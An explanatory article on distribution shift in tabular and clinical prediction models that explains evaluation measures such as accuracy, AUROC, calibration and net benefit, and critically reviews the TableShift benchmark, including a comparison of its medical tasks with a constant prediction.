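# Distribution-shift benchmarks for tabular and clinical prediction: what they test and what they miss

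## Distribution shift and the ways to score a prediction

Distribution shift is a difference between a prediction model's training data and the data it is later applied to. A hospital may buy a risk score developed only on another hospital's patients, or a bank may apply last decade's credit model to this decade's borrowers. Many such models use tabular data, such as survey answers, credit files and hospital records, and researchers have built public benchmarks to measure how much worse these models perform on an unfamiliar population. These benchmarks usually measure accuracy, the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct, but people who act on a prediction often need something else from it. A doctor who reads "30% risk" needs that estimate to be right, meaning that about 30 of every 100 such patients have the disease, and needs the resulting treatment to do more good than harm overall,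 but a good benchmark score does not guarantee either.

ADNEX is a clinical model for tabular data that estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Its training data form a table with one row for each of 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. Most columns hold features, meaning facts known before the operation, such as age and ultrasound findings. Another column holds the outcome, or label, which is either malignant or benign. Training produces a rule that turns a row of features into a probability. The surgeon compares that probability with a decision threshold, the predicted risk above which one acts, in this case by choosing advanced rather than conservative surgery. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) calculated 32 performance measures for ADNEX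 on 894 women who entered a later study between 2015 and 2019. This is external validation, the clinical term for testing a finished model on people from another place or time.

Gradient-boosted trees are often the strongest models on tabular data. A gradient-boosted model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which sorts cases into groups by a few yes-or-no questions about their features and gives each group a number. Training adds the trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors that the earlier ones leave. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) uses three common programs of this kind, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, as baselines on its 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks.

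### Three kinds of shift

Let x be a case's features and y its outcome. p(x) describes how common each combination of features is in a population, p(y) describes how common each outcome is, and p(y|x) describes how probable each outcome is for a case with given features. A shift can change any of these distributions.

Covariate shift is a change in p(x). Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, give the example of a model developed on adults and evaluated in children. In the strict sense, p(y|x) stays the same. A patient with given features has the same risk in both populations, and only how common such patients are differs. A model with exactly the right p(y|x) would keep predicting the right risks. Real models only approximate p(y|x), usually least accurately where training cases were few, so covariate shift can still make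 a classifier underperform, as *Shift Happens* (2021) points out.

Label shift is a change in p(y). For a yes-or-no outcome, this means a change in prevalence, the share of cases in which the outcome occurs. The strict definition, which *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) states formally, also requires the distribution of features within each outcome to stay the same. For example, sick and healthy patients each look as they did before, but the proportion who are sick changes. Other papers call label shift "prior probability shift" or "target shift".

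Concept shift, also written Y|X-shift, is a change in p(y|x), so the same features now correspond to a different risk. For example, Wan and colleagues note that the relation between Covid-19 symptoms, imaging and severity changed as people got vaccinated and new variants appeared.

These definitions overlap, partly because of arithmetic. Suppose a disease affects 10% of younger and 40% of older patients. A clinic with equal numbers of each has a prevalence of 25%. If four in five patients are older, the prevalence is 34%, although the risk in each age group is unchanged. A pure covariate shift has therefore also changed p(y). Strict label shift also changes p(y|x), since a given symptom indicates a lower risk where the disease is rarer. Gardner and colleagues therefore use "label shift" for any change in p(y), and admit that this stretches the term. They add that almost all real shifts are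 an unknown mixture of the three.

Clinical practice gives more reasons why types of shift mix. One of Wan and colleagues' examples of label shift is a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein. Developers built it on secondary-care patients. In primary care, where fewer patients have a clot, the model had lower sensitivity (the share of people with the condition whom it flags) and lower specificity (the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged). Strict label shift could not have changed either measure, because each depends only on the distribution of features within one outcome group. Something besides the prevalence must have differed, perhaps the severity of the clots that general practitioners see.

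Unmeasured factors have a similar effect. Wan and colleagues describe sleep apnoea research that compared patients at sleep clinics with people from the general population. Matching the two groups on every measured characteristic did not make predictions equally good in both, because nobody had measured everything that gets a person referred to a sleep clinic.

### What each measure tells a user

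Once a model has a threshold, every case falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). With n cases in total,

accuracy = (TP + TN) / n.

At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX produced 414 true positives, 296 true negatives, 164 false positives and 20 false negatives among the 894 women, an accuracy of 0.794. Accuracy suits a user who wants to know how often the classification is correct and considers false positives and false negatives equally bad. Benchmarks calculate it twice, on in-distribution (ID) test data from the training population and on out-of-distribution (OOD) test data from a different one. The shift gap is OOD performance minus ID performance for the same model, so a negative gap in accuracy means the model was less accurate on the OOD data.

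Accuracy equals sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence), so a change in prevalence can raise or lower it even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, conclude that comparing accuracies from samples with different prevalences is generally not meaningful. A useful reference point is the constant prediction, which gives every case the more common label in the training data. Its accuracy is 95% for a disease that affects 5% of people in both the training and test populations.

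Accuracy can also be higher for a wrong model than for a right one. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people each, so that they knew everyone's true risk, and set the treatment threshold at 10%. Using the true risks gave an accuracy of 0.408. A distorted model, which divided every risk below 50% by ten and pushed the rest towards 100%, had an accuracy of 0.737. The distortion in effect moved the threshold to 50%, where accuracy is highest, and left everyone with a true risk between 10% and 50% untreated.

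AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the positive case scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / (positive cases × negative cases).

An AUROC of 0.5 means the model cannot tell cases with the outcome from cases without it, and 1 means a perfect ranking. AUROC suits someone who has to decide whom to see first, but it doesn't measure whether the risks themselves are right. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, yet even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Specialists disagree on how much weight AUROC deserves. Van Calster and colleagues include it in their recommended core set, along with a calibration plot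 and net benefit, whereas Flores and colleagues consider ranking measures a poor fit for real deployments.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, and it matters to anyone who takes a risk at face value. Several numbers summarise it. Two of them come from a small regression on the log-odds scale, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), p is the predicted risk and r the actual one:

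logit(r) = a + logit(p) gives the calibration intercept a;

logit(r) = a + b × logit(p) gives the calibration slope b.

The intercept should be 0, and a positive value means that the model underestimates risk on average. The slope should be 1. Below 1, the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts cases into groups by predicted risk and averages the mismatch:

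ECE = sum over groups of (group size / n) × |mean predicted risk − observed frequency|.

ECE depends on how one groups the predictions, and chance alone keeps it above zero. In the simulation above, even the true risks had an average ECE of 0.033.

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between predicted risk and outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0:

Brier score = (1/n) × sum over cases of (p − y)².

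The Brier score measures how close predictions come to what happened, with lower scores being better, and it combines ranking and calibration in one number. It also depends on prevalence. Giving everyone the prevalence as their risk scores 0.25 when half the cases are positive and 0.09 when a tenth are, so a low Brier score for a rare disease may mean little. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argue in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (2017) that the score also doesn't measure whether a model is worth using.

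Good calibration is not enough either. A model that gives every patient the prevalence as their risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone make decisions. A model can also rank patients well but be poorly calibrated. In the public part of eICU, an intensive-care database, Flores and colleagues found that an established mortality score ranked risk more accurately among African American patients than among Caucasian patients, yet was badly miscalibrated for the African American patients. They warn that the sample is too small to generalise from.

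Some models give a set of possible outcomes, or an interval for a quantity, instead of a single risk. For these the relevant measure is coverage:

coverage = (cases whose true outcome lies in the model's set or interval) / n.

Coverage is how often the prediction set contains the true label. A model can reach 100% coverage by answering "malignant or benign" for every patient, so the size of the sets matters too. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use labelled cases held back from training to size the sets, aiming for a coverage chosen in advance, such as 90%.

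Net benefit is the measure for a user who asks whether acting on the model does more good than harm:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t), where t is the decision threshold.

The threshold also expresses how bad one error is compared with the other. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* works through a case in which missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary invasive procedure. The procedure is then worthwhile above a risk of 1/(4 + 1), or 20%, and each false positive cancels a quarter of a true positive, since 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The threshold is a medical judgement, and people differ over it. Clinicians from several countries put reasonable thresholds for ADNEX anywhere from 5% to 40%.

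A model should have a higher net benefit than both acting on nobody, which scores zero, and acting on everybody, which is scored by classifying every case as positive. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.443, compared with 0.428 for advanced surgery on all 894 women. The difference is equivalent to finding between one and two more true positives per 100 women with no additional false positives, which looks much more modest than an AUROC of 0.911.

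Van Calster and colleagues then recalibrated ADNEX, adjusting its predicted risks with data from the new population without rebuilding the model.

| Measure for ADNEX | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (10% threshold) | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
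| Net benefit (10% threshold) | 0.443 | 0.444 |

The intercept and slope are perfect because the same women were used to recalibrate the model and to test it. ADNEX had underestimated risk, so recalibration moved more women above the 10% risk threshold. Sensitivity rose from 0.954 to 0.984, and specificity fell from 0.643 to 0.415. This is a clear loss in accuracy, but a 10% threshold implies that finding one malignant tumour justifies nine unnecessary operations, and by that weighting the change is a very slight gain.

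### When the prevalence falls

Some of these measures stay constant under one kind of shift but change under another. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves that sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay constant under strict label shift. It also proves that a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated under strict covariate shift, though its AUROC will usually change. Prognosis tends towards covariate shift, whereas diagnosis tends towards label shift because a disease causes the symptoms used to infer it.

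Published validations of cardiovascular models fit the idea. The variance in AUROC between original and later studies was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. However, only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic, and the data included no calibration figures, so the claim about calibration was not tested. Van Amsterdam also concedes that pure shifts may be unrealistic, because many diagnostic models use features such as age, which the disease does not cause.

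The pure case is still the easiest place to see how far the measures can part. The following example is constructed, and it says nothing about how often this happens in practice. A model acts at a 20% threshold, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.85. It moves from a population with a prevalence of 20% to one with 5%, under strict label shift. With 2,000 patients in each:

| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 5% |
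|---|---|---|
| Patients with / without the disease | 400 / 1,600 | 100 / 1,900 |
| True positives | 240 | 60 |
| False positives | 240 | 285 |
| True negatives | 1,360 | 1,615 |
| Accuracy | 80.0% | 83.75% |
| AUROC | unchanged | unchanged |
| Net benefit | 0.090 | −0.006 |

Accuracy rises because the model is better at recognising healthy people than sick ones, and there are now more healthy people. A benchmark would record a shift gap in accuracy of +3.75 percentage points. Net benefit meanwhile goes from 240/2,000 − (240/2,000) × 0.25 = 0.090 to 60/2,000 − (285/2,000) × 0.25 ≈ −0.006. That is below zero, so the clinic would now do better to switch the model off and act on nobody. The flagged patients show why. Half of them used to have the disease, and now 60 of 345 do, or 17.4%. That is less than the 20% at which treatment starts to pay. (The constant prediction, "no disease", would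 have matched the model's 80% accuracy in the old population and would reach 95% in the new one.)

The individual risks have gone wrong too, and here the damage has an exact formula. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a patient is sick are the prevalence odds times a likelihood ratio, which states how much more common the patient's features are among the sick than among the healthy. Strict label shift leaves that ratio alone. So one only needs to exchange the prevalence odds, a correction that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives for classifiers in general:

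new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds).

For a patient to whom the model gives a 30% risk, assuming that its risks were correct in the old population:

(0.30/0.70) × (0.05/0.95) / (0.20/0.80) = 0.429 × 0.0526 / 0.25 ≈ 0.090,

and odds of 0.090 correspond to a risk of 0.090/1.090, or about 8.3%. A patient right at the threshold, with a predicted risk of 20%, now has a true risk of 5%. To find people whose true risk really is 20%, one would have to look for a predicted risk of about 54%. In terms of the measures above, the calibration slope is still 1 and the intercept has dropped from 0 to ln(0.0526/0.25), about −1.56.

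With the corrected risks, the model would flag only patients whose true risk is above 20%, and its net benefit could not fall below zero. But the correction requires the new prevalence, and Wan and colleagues note that an accurate figure is hard to obtain when a model is in clinical use. The shift must also be of the strict kind. In the thrombosis example, sensitivity and specificity had fallen along with the prevalence, and multiplying the odds by a single factor can't be relied on to correct that.

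## TableShift: how it was built and what it reported

Before 2023, researchers studying distribution shift had large public benchmarks for images and text but nothing comparable for tables. Gardner and colleagues built TableShift as a tabular benchmark and presented it in December 2023 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They had reason to doubt that findings from images would apply to tables, because neural networks far outperform other models on images, while boosted trees still compete with them on tables. Many methods for handling shift had also not been tested on tables.

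TableShift is also a Python package that loads any of 15 datasets, each with separate training and test populations, in a few lines of code. Assembling the data by hand would be tedious, since the sepsis records alone fill more than 40,000 files. The table below lists the tasks, with the shift gap in accuracy (in percentage points) for a tuned XGBoost or LightGBM model in the last column.

| Task | What the model predicts | OOD population | Gap in accuracy |
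|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | Pupil's next answer is correct | 10 schools absent from training | −34.49 |
| HELOC | Repayment of a home equity credit line | Applicants with a poor outside credit rating | −22.58 |
| Public health insurance | Low-income person has public cover | People with disabilities | −14.46 |
| College Scorecard | College has a low completion rate | Certain types of college, such as seminaries and art schools | −11.16 |
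| ICU mortality | Patient dies in hospital | Medicare and Medicaid patients | −6.30 |
| Sepsis | Sepsis begins within 6 hours | Patients over 47 hours into an ICU stay | −6.05 |
| Hospital readmission | Diabetic patient returns within 30 days | Patients admitted through the emergency room | −5.94 |
| Childhood lead | High level of lead in the blood | Children in or near poverty | −5.12 |
| Diabetes | Diabetes diagnosis | Everyone except white non-Hispanic people | −4.48 |
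| Hypertension | High blood pressure diagnosis, age 50 and over | Overweight and obese people | −4.36 |
| ICU length of stay | Stay exceeds 3 days | Medicare patients | −3.39 |
| Voting | Person votes in a presidential election | The US South | −2.58 |
| Food stamps | Household receives food stamps | Four south-central states | −2.39 |
| Unemployment | Person is unemployed | People without a high school education | −1.28 |
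| Income | Income of at least $56,000 | New England | −1.25 |

Many of these splits imitate how data collection can leave people out. Health studies in the US have tended to recruit white participants, so the diabetes models are trained on white respondents and tested on everyone else. The insurance split is based on disability because surveys by post or telephone can miss people with certain disabilities. The sepsis split imitates a hospital that develops a model on the first two days of intensive care and then uses it for patients who stay longer.

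### Choosing tasks that have a gap

Gardner and colleagues required public, real-world data with at least three features, at least 1,000 rows and a meaningful yes-or-no outcome. They also included a task only if well-tuned standard models had significantly different accuracies on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data.

If a task had a known split that was likely to hurt performance, Gardner and colleagues tried it first and kept it if tuned XGBoost and LightGBM models showed a performance gap of at least one point. Where no split was obvious, they searched the literature for a variable that could plausibly change in practice. They held out each value of that variable in turn, trained on the rest, and kept the value that produced the largest gap. They repeated this until they had a split that was both realistic and harmful to performance. For example, the readmission data record 21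 ways into hospital, including physician referral and transfer from another hospital. After trying various admission sources, they held out patients admitted through the emergency room.

The sepsis data come from two hospitals, so the natural test was to train on one and test on the other. Gardner and colleagues mention, without giving figures, that the tuned baselines showed no performance gap between the hospitals. They therefore split the data by time already spent in the ICU.

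This procedure makes sense for comparing methods, because a task without a gap can't show which method closes gaps best. But it means that nobody can use TableShift to estimate how common harmful shifts are. All 15 tasks have a gap because Gardner and colleagues looked for tasks with gaps, and nobody knows how many splits they tried and dropped. The sizes of the gaps are unrepresentative too. The mean gap in accuracy is −8.4 points and the median −5.1, but neither number is a forecast of how much accuracy a particular hospital would lose. For readmission, the benchmark includes only the worst split that the search found. Gardner and colleagues accept part of this, and limit their conclusions to shifts that resemble those in the benchmark.

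The voting task barely meets TableShift's own standard for inclusion. Its gap of −2.58 points has a standard error of 1.6 points because the ID test set has only 520 people, so the gap isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

Seven of the tasks are medical: diabetes, hypertension, childhood lead, readmission, sepsis and the two ICU tasks. None is split by hospital or calendar year, although a hospital that buys a model and keeps using it will face both changes. The ICU tasks could not be split by hospital because all the patients come from one hospital in Boston. The diabetes and hypertension data cover several survey years, so they could have been split by year. The only hospital split the paper mentions is the harmless one for sepsis, which involved two hospitals, too few to conclude that moving a sepsis model between hospitals is generally safe.

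### The experiment

Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods. The four baselines were the three boosted-tree programs and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic neural network. Five more were neural networks designed for tables. The other ten were training methods meant to help with shift. Two of these guard against bad cases near the training data, two address changes in prevalence, and six are for domain generalization, which means training on several populations to do well on an unseen one.

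For each method and task, the researchers tried up to 100 combinations of the settings that are chosen before training, such as the depth of the trees. They trained every version only on the training data and kept the one with the best accuracy on ID validation data, which are cases from the training population set aside for this choice. They then measured its accuracy on the ID and OOD test sets. No method received any information about the target population, not even its features without outcomes.

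Researchers who choose settings by OOD accuracy use knowledge that somebody deploying a model in a new place won't have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argued in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that a domain generalization method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They tested such methods on seven image datasets and found that none outperformed ordinary training done carefully. TableShift follows their procedure for choosing settings.

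### How group DRO works

Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss, where loss is a number that grows as predictions get further from the actual outcomes. A group that makes up 1% of the training cases contributes only 1% of that average, so a model can do badly on it at little cost. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of the worst-off group instead:

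minimize, over possible models, the maximum over groups g of (average loss in group g).

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced a training algorithm that does this efficiently:

1. Give every group a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Take a training case and compute the model's loss on it.
3. Multiply the weight of that case's group by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
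4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the case, in proportion to the group's weight.
5. Repeat with another case.

Suppose two groups both start with a weight of 0.5, and the model's losses on them are 0.2 and 0.8. With η = 1, the weights become about 0.35 and 0.65 after one case from each. The model then learns more from the group with the higher loss, until another group's loss becomes the highest.

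One of their tests used photographs of birds, with most waterbirds against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land, so a model can classify most images correctly from the background alone. With tuned settings, ordinary training reached 97.0% accuracy on average but 63.7% in the worst group, while group DRO reached 93.5% on average and 91.4% in the worst group. Group DRO fails if the network fits its training data perfectly, because every group's loss is then close to zero, leaving no worst group to improve. Sagawa and colleagues had to stop training early or penalize large parameters to prevent this.

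*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) applies the same idea to TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. Such a model is pretrained on many tables and predicts on a new one from labelled examples given as input, without retraining. The method raised worst-case accuracy from 64.2% to 68.3% on average across three shifts and hardly changed mean accuracy, but on one of the three shifts, worst-case accuracy fell by 5.4 points.

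Group DRO protects against a change in the mix of known groups. If waterbirds on land became half of all images, the model's accuracy would still be at least about that of its worst group. TableShift is harder because the test population is one the model has never seen. In the food stamps task, for example, the training groups are nine census regions and the test population is a tenth region. Group DRO guarantees nothing for that region unless it resembles a mixture of the other nine. Group DRO is also vulnerable to noisy data, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. If one group's recorded outcomes contain many errors, its loss stays high whatever the model predicts, and training concentrates on fitting the errors.

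### How V-REx works

Domain generalization methods are meant for exactly the case of an unseen population. V-REx, short for variance risk extrapolation, looks for a model whose loss is about equal in every training population, in the hope that it will then be similar in a new one. Training computes the average loss R in each population, adds these losses up, and adds a penalty for how much they differ:

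objective = sum of the R's + β × variance of the R's.

It then adjusts the model to lower the objective and starts again. The number β sets how much equal losses matter compared with low loss. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) proves that as β grows without limit, the objective becomes infinite for any model whose losses are unequal.

Suppose model A has losses of 0.2 and 0.4 on two training populations, so its sum is 0.6 and its variance is 0.01. Model B has a loss of 0.35 on both, so its sum is 0.7 and its variance is zero. With β = 5, the objective is 0.65 for A and 0.70 for B, so A is preferred. With β = 20, A's objective rises to 0.80 and B is preferred, although B is much worse than A on one population and only slightly better on the other. The penalty shrinks as the losses become more equal, even if that happens because the lower loss has risen.

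As *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) explains, group DRO considers mixtures of the training populations, while risk extrapolation also allows negative weights, which stand for populations more extreme than any in the training data. The word "extrapolation" refers to this difference. If the losses are all equal, the weighted total is the same for any weights that add up to 1. However, a real new population may not be an exaggerated version of the old ones. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) also objected in *Risk Variance Penalization* that V-REx lacked theoretical support for both its motivation and how it works, and they proposed a slightly different penalty to provide that support.

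### Boosted trees held up best

To compare methods across tasks, Gardner and colleagues divided each method's OOD accuracy by the best that any method achieved on the same task, and averaged the results. CatBoost scored 0.994. The best neural network for tables, FT-Transformer, scored 0.968, XGBoost and LightGBM 0.964, and V-REx came last with 0.876. (Group DRO and the domain generalization methods could run on only some of the tasks, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the rest.)

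CatBoost wasn't the best model on every task. LightGBM had an OOD accuracy of 0.634 on hypertension, compared with CatBoost's 0.599, and the plain MLP was slightly ahead on voting. But no method consistently beat the tree-based models, even though Gardner and colleagues had picked splits that hurt XGBoost and LightGBM. Gardner (2024) later concluded in *Toward Robust, Reliable, and Generalizable Models for Tabular Data* that simple, standard models with low ID error are as robust as any.

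Small differences in the ranking mean little, because most results come from a single round of tuning. When the researchers repeated the tuning on three tasks with different random starting points, LightGBM's OOD accuracy on College Scorecard ranged from 0.822 to 0.839.

The ranking is also three years old and contains no foundation models. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, have since tested nine of them on three TableShift tasks and report losses in AUROC of 0.003 to 0.060. (They define the gap as ID minus OOD, so their positive numbers are losses.)

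### Did the robustness methods narrow the gap?

Gardner and colleagues report that methods designed for shift tend to narrow the accuracy gap by lowering ID accuracy instead of raising OOD accuracy. The plain MLP averages 0.845 on ID data and 0.774 on OOD data, a gap of −7.1 points. Group DRO, which uses the same kind of network, averages 0.832 and 0.791, a gap of −4.1 points.

However, these averages cover different tasks. The MLP's include ASSISTments, where it lost 35 points. Group DRO and the domain generalization methods never ran on ASSISTments, because treating some 700 schools as separate training populations was impractical. Nine tasks have results for all the methods below, and averaging the published accuracies over those nine gives a different picture:

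| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.853 | 0.818 | −3.5 |
| XGBoost | 0.849 | 0.805 | −4.5 |
| Plain MLP | 0.835 | 0.795 | −4.0 |
| Group DRO | 0.832 | 0.791 | −4.1 |
| DANN (domain generalization) | 0.816 | 0.769 | −4.6 |
| V-REx (domain generalization) | 0.786 | 0.720 | −6.6 |

On equal terms, group DRO performed about the same as the plain MLP, while all six domain generalization methods had lower ID accuracy than the MLP and a wider gap between ID and OOD accuracy. V-REx did particularly badly on unemployment, with an OOD accuracy of 0.800 against the MLP's 0.960. This leaves little evidence of a trade-off in which a method gives up some ID accuracy for a smaller drop under shift.

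Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that methods such as group DRO might have done better with stronger networks. They partly tested this by combining group DRO with three of the better neural networks on five tasks, and found little or no evidence of a smaller gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy. Adding group DRO to FT-Transformer lowered its OOD accuracy on College Scorecard from 0.859 to 0.815.

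### Accuracy at home and accuracy elsewhere

Across all tasks and methods, ID and OOD accuracy have a correlation of 0.81. Gardner and colleagues infer that improving a model's ID accuracy is likely to improve its OOD accuracy, though they offer no theory of why.

The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy pools all the tasks, and much of it comes from differences between them. Unemployment is easy to predict in both populations and ICU length of stay is hard in both, so the pooled accuracies would correlate even if there were no correlation within each task. Someone choosing between two models for one task needs to know whether the model with the higher ID accuracy also has the higher OOD accuracy. This was generally true on College Scorecard, where CatBoost led on both test sets and the weakest methods trailed on both. Childhood lead provides no evidence either way, because all 12 methods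 that ran on it had the same accuracies, 0.971 ID and 0.920 OOD. On HELOC, a network called ResNet had the best ID accuracy, 0.748 to CatBoost's 0.727, but its OOD accuracy was only 0.431, compared with 0.582 for CatBoost.

The accuracy gap also rises with the change in prevalence, which Gardner and colleagues measure as the squared difference between the two prevalences. For public health insurance, where prevalence goes from 22.4% to 63.6%, this is 0.412², or 0.170. The squared difference has a correlation of about 0.7 with the size of the accuracy gap, whereas their approximate measures of covariate and concept shift had no clear relation to it.

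The TableShift paper also reports that ID accuracy and the change in prevalence together explain over 99% of the variance in OOD accuracy. That is hard to reconcile with the results on individual tasks. Prevalence changed much less in ASSISTments, from 69.5% to 43.7%, than in public health insurance, yet the gap between ID and OOD accuracy was more than twice as large. A rough recomputation from the published results gives about 85%. The higher figure comes from measuring variance around zero instead of around the mean, which inflates the score of any model whose predictions are in the right general range.

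Even so, 85% is a lot, and Gardner and colleagues suggest that better methods for label shift could reduce gaps. The two they tried didn't work. Group DRO with the outcomes as its groups had an OOD accuracy of 0.364 on public health insurance, compared with 0.612 for the plain MLP.

Part of the link between the gap and prevalence is arithmetic. On HELOC, eight of the 12 methods had accuracies of exactly 0.745 before the shift and 0.431 after it, the same as predicting one class for every example. Their gap of −31.4 points therefore comes entirely from the rise in prevalence from 25.5% to 56.9%.

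## TableShift's medical tasks compared with a constant prediction

On HELOC, most methods matched the accuracies of a rule that gives every applicant the same answer. The same check is possible on the seven medical tasks because Gardner and colleagues publish each method's accuracy and the prevalence in each test set, although their 19 methods don't include a constant prediction. A rule that answers "no" for everyone is right about everyone without the outcome, so its accuracy is 1 minus the prevalence. The constant's scores below, and all comparisons with them, are calculated from the published figures and do not appear in the TableShift paper. The last column gives the number of methods whose ID and OOD accuracies both equal the constant's to three decimals.

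| Task | Prevalence, ID → OOD | Constant's accuracy, ID → OOD | CatBoost's accuracy, ID → OOD | Methods equal to the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood lead | 2.9% → 8.0% | 0.971 → 0.920 | 0.971 → 0.920 | 12 of 12 |
| Sepsis | 1.2% → 7.5% | 0.988 → 0.925 | 0.988 → 0.925 | 11 of 12 |
| ICU mortality | 8.5% → 12.4% | 0.915 → 0.876 | 0.934 → 0.892 | 11 of 17 |
| Diabetes | 12.7% → 17.4% | 0.873 → 0.826 | 0.877 → 0.833 | 5 of 19 |
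| Hospital readmission | 41.6% → 49.4% | 0.584 → 0.506 | 0.659 → 0.618 | 2 of 19 |
| ICU length of stay | 39.8% → 45.6% | 0.602 → 0.544 | 0.710 → 0.674 | 4 of 17 |
| Hypertension | 40.2% → 58.4% | 0.598 → 0.416 | 0.670 → 0.599 | 1 of 12 |
| HELOC (not medical) | 25.5% → 56.9% | 0.745 → 0.431 | 0.727 → 0.582 | 8 of 12 |

The childhood lead task simulates using a cheap questionnaire to predict the result of an expensive blood test. About 920 of the 11,466 children in the OOD test set have a high lead level. Predicting that no child has a high level would give an accuracy of 0.920, the same as every method in the benchmark. On the sepsis task, only LightGBM's OOD accuracy differs from that of a constant prediction. It is 0.928 instead of 0.925, or roughly 400 more correct predictions in 134,402 rows.

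These scores don't prove that the models are bad, because even a model that predicts every risk exactly could have the same accuracy as a constant prediction. Accuracy is calculated from yes-or-no predictions, and a model's prediction usually counts as "yes" when the predicted risk is above 50%. With a prevalence of 2.9%, a child would need about 17 times the average risk to exceed that threshold, and the questionnaire answers may never identify such a child. In the sepsis data, a row would need more than 40 times the average risk.

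Choosing each method's settings by in-distribution validation accuracy makes this worse. On the childhood lead task, all models that flag nobody would have the same accuracy, so selecting by accuracy can't separate those that rank children well by risk from those that have learned nothing.

Models clearly beat the constant when the outcome is common. On readmission, CatBoost is ahead by 7.5 points on ID data and 11.2 on OOD data. On ICU length of stay, it is ahead by 10.8 and 13.0 points. ICU mortality is an intermediate case, since only the three boosted-tree programs beat the constant on both ID and OOD data, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. On diabetes, CatBoost has a small lead of 0.7 points on OOD data, which is too large to be chance given the 209,375 people in that test set.

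The OOD leads over the constant prediction on hypertension and HELOC are misleadingly large. In both tasks the outcome goes from a minority of cases in training to a majority in the OOD data, so the constant is wrong for most people. Someone who knew only about this change could predict "yes" for everyone and score 0.584 on hypertension and 0.569 on HELOC, close to CatBoost's 0.599 and 0.582.

Some of the robustness methods' results are no better than the constant's. V-REx, which came last in the benchmark, has exactly the constant's accuracies on diabetes, readmission, food stamps and voting. Over the nine tasks on which it ran, V-REx averages 0.786 on ID data and 0.720 on OOD data, slightly below the constant's 0.789 and 0.725. Group DRO, with the outcomes as its groups, scored 0.364 on public health insurance, the same as the constant.

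### Equal accuracy can hide different predictions

Two models with equal accuracy can give different answers. The ID test set for childhood lead has about 43 children with a high lead level. A model that correctly flags ten of them and wrongly flags ten other children has the same accuracy as one that flags nobody. At least a few of the methods' answers must differ, because the published confidence interval on OOD data starts at 0.914 for CatBoost and XGBoost and at 0.915 for the other ten. But 12 methods are unlikely to reach the same ID and OOD accuracies by balancing their errors in this way, so they probably flag almost nobody.

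Accuracy gives even less information about ranking. A model could assign a risk of 10% to every child with a high lead level and 1% to every other child. Because no risk exceeds 50%, its accuracy would equal the constant's, but its AUROC would be 1. The constant's AUROC is 0.5 because it assigns every child the same risk. A clinic could use the model, but not the constant, to decide which children to test.

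### Why the constant's gap is the change in prevalence

Write π for the prevalence. For a constant "no", the shift gap in accuracy is

(1 − π OOD) − (1 − π ID) = π ID − π OOD.

For childhood lead, always predicting "no" gives a gap of 2.9 − 8.0 = −5.1 percentage points, and the tuned tree model's published gap is −5.12. Accuracy falls because "no" is wrong for a larger share of the poorer children, not because any child is harder to assess. With training on the poorer children and testing on the rest, the constant's gap would be +5.1 points.

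A model that flags some cases has part of the same gap. If its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the formula that links accuracy to prevalence gives

gap = (sensitivity − specificity) × (π OOD − π ID).

The constant prediction has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the first factor is −1. For a model with a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.98, the factor would be −0.68. If the prevalence rose by five points, the model's accuracy would fall by 3.4 points even though its sensitivity and specificity had not changed.

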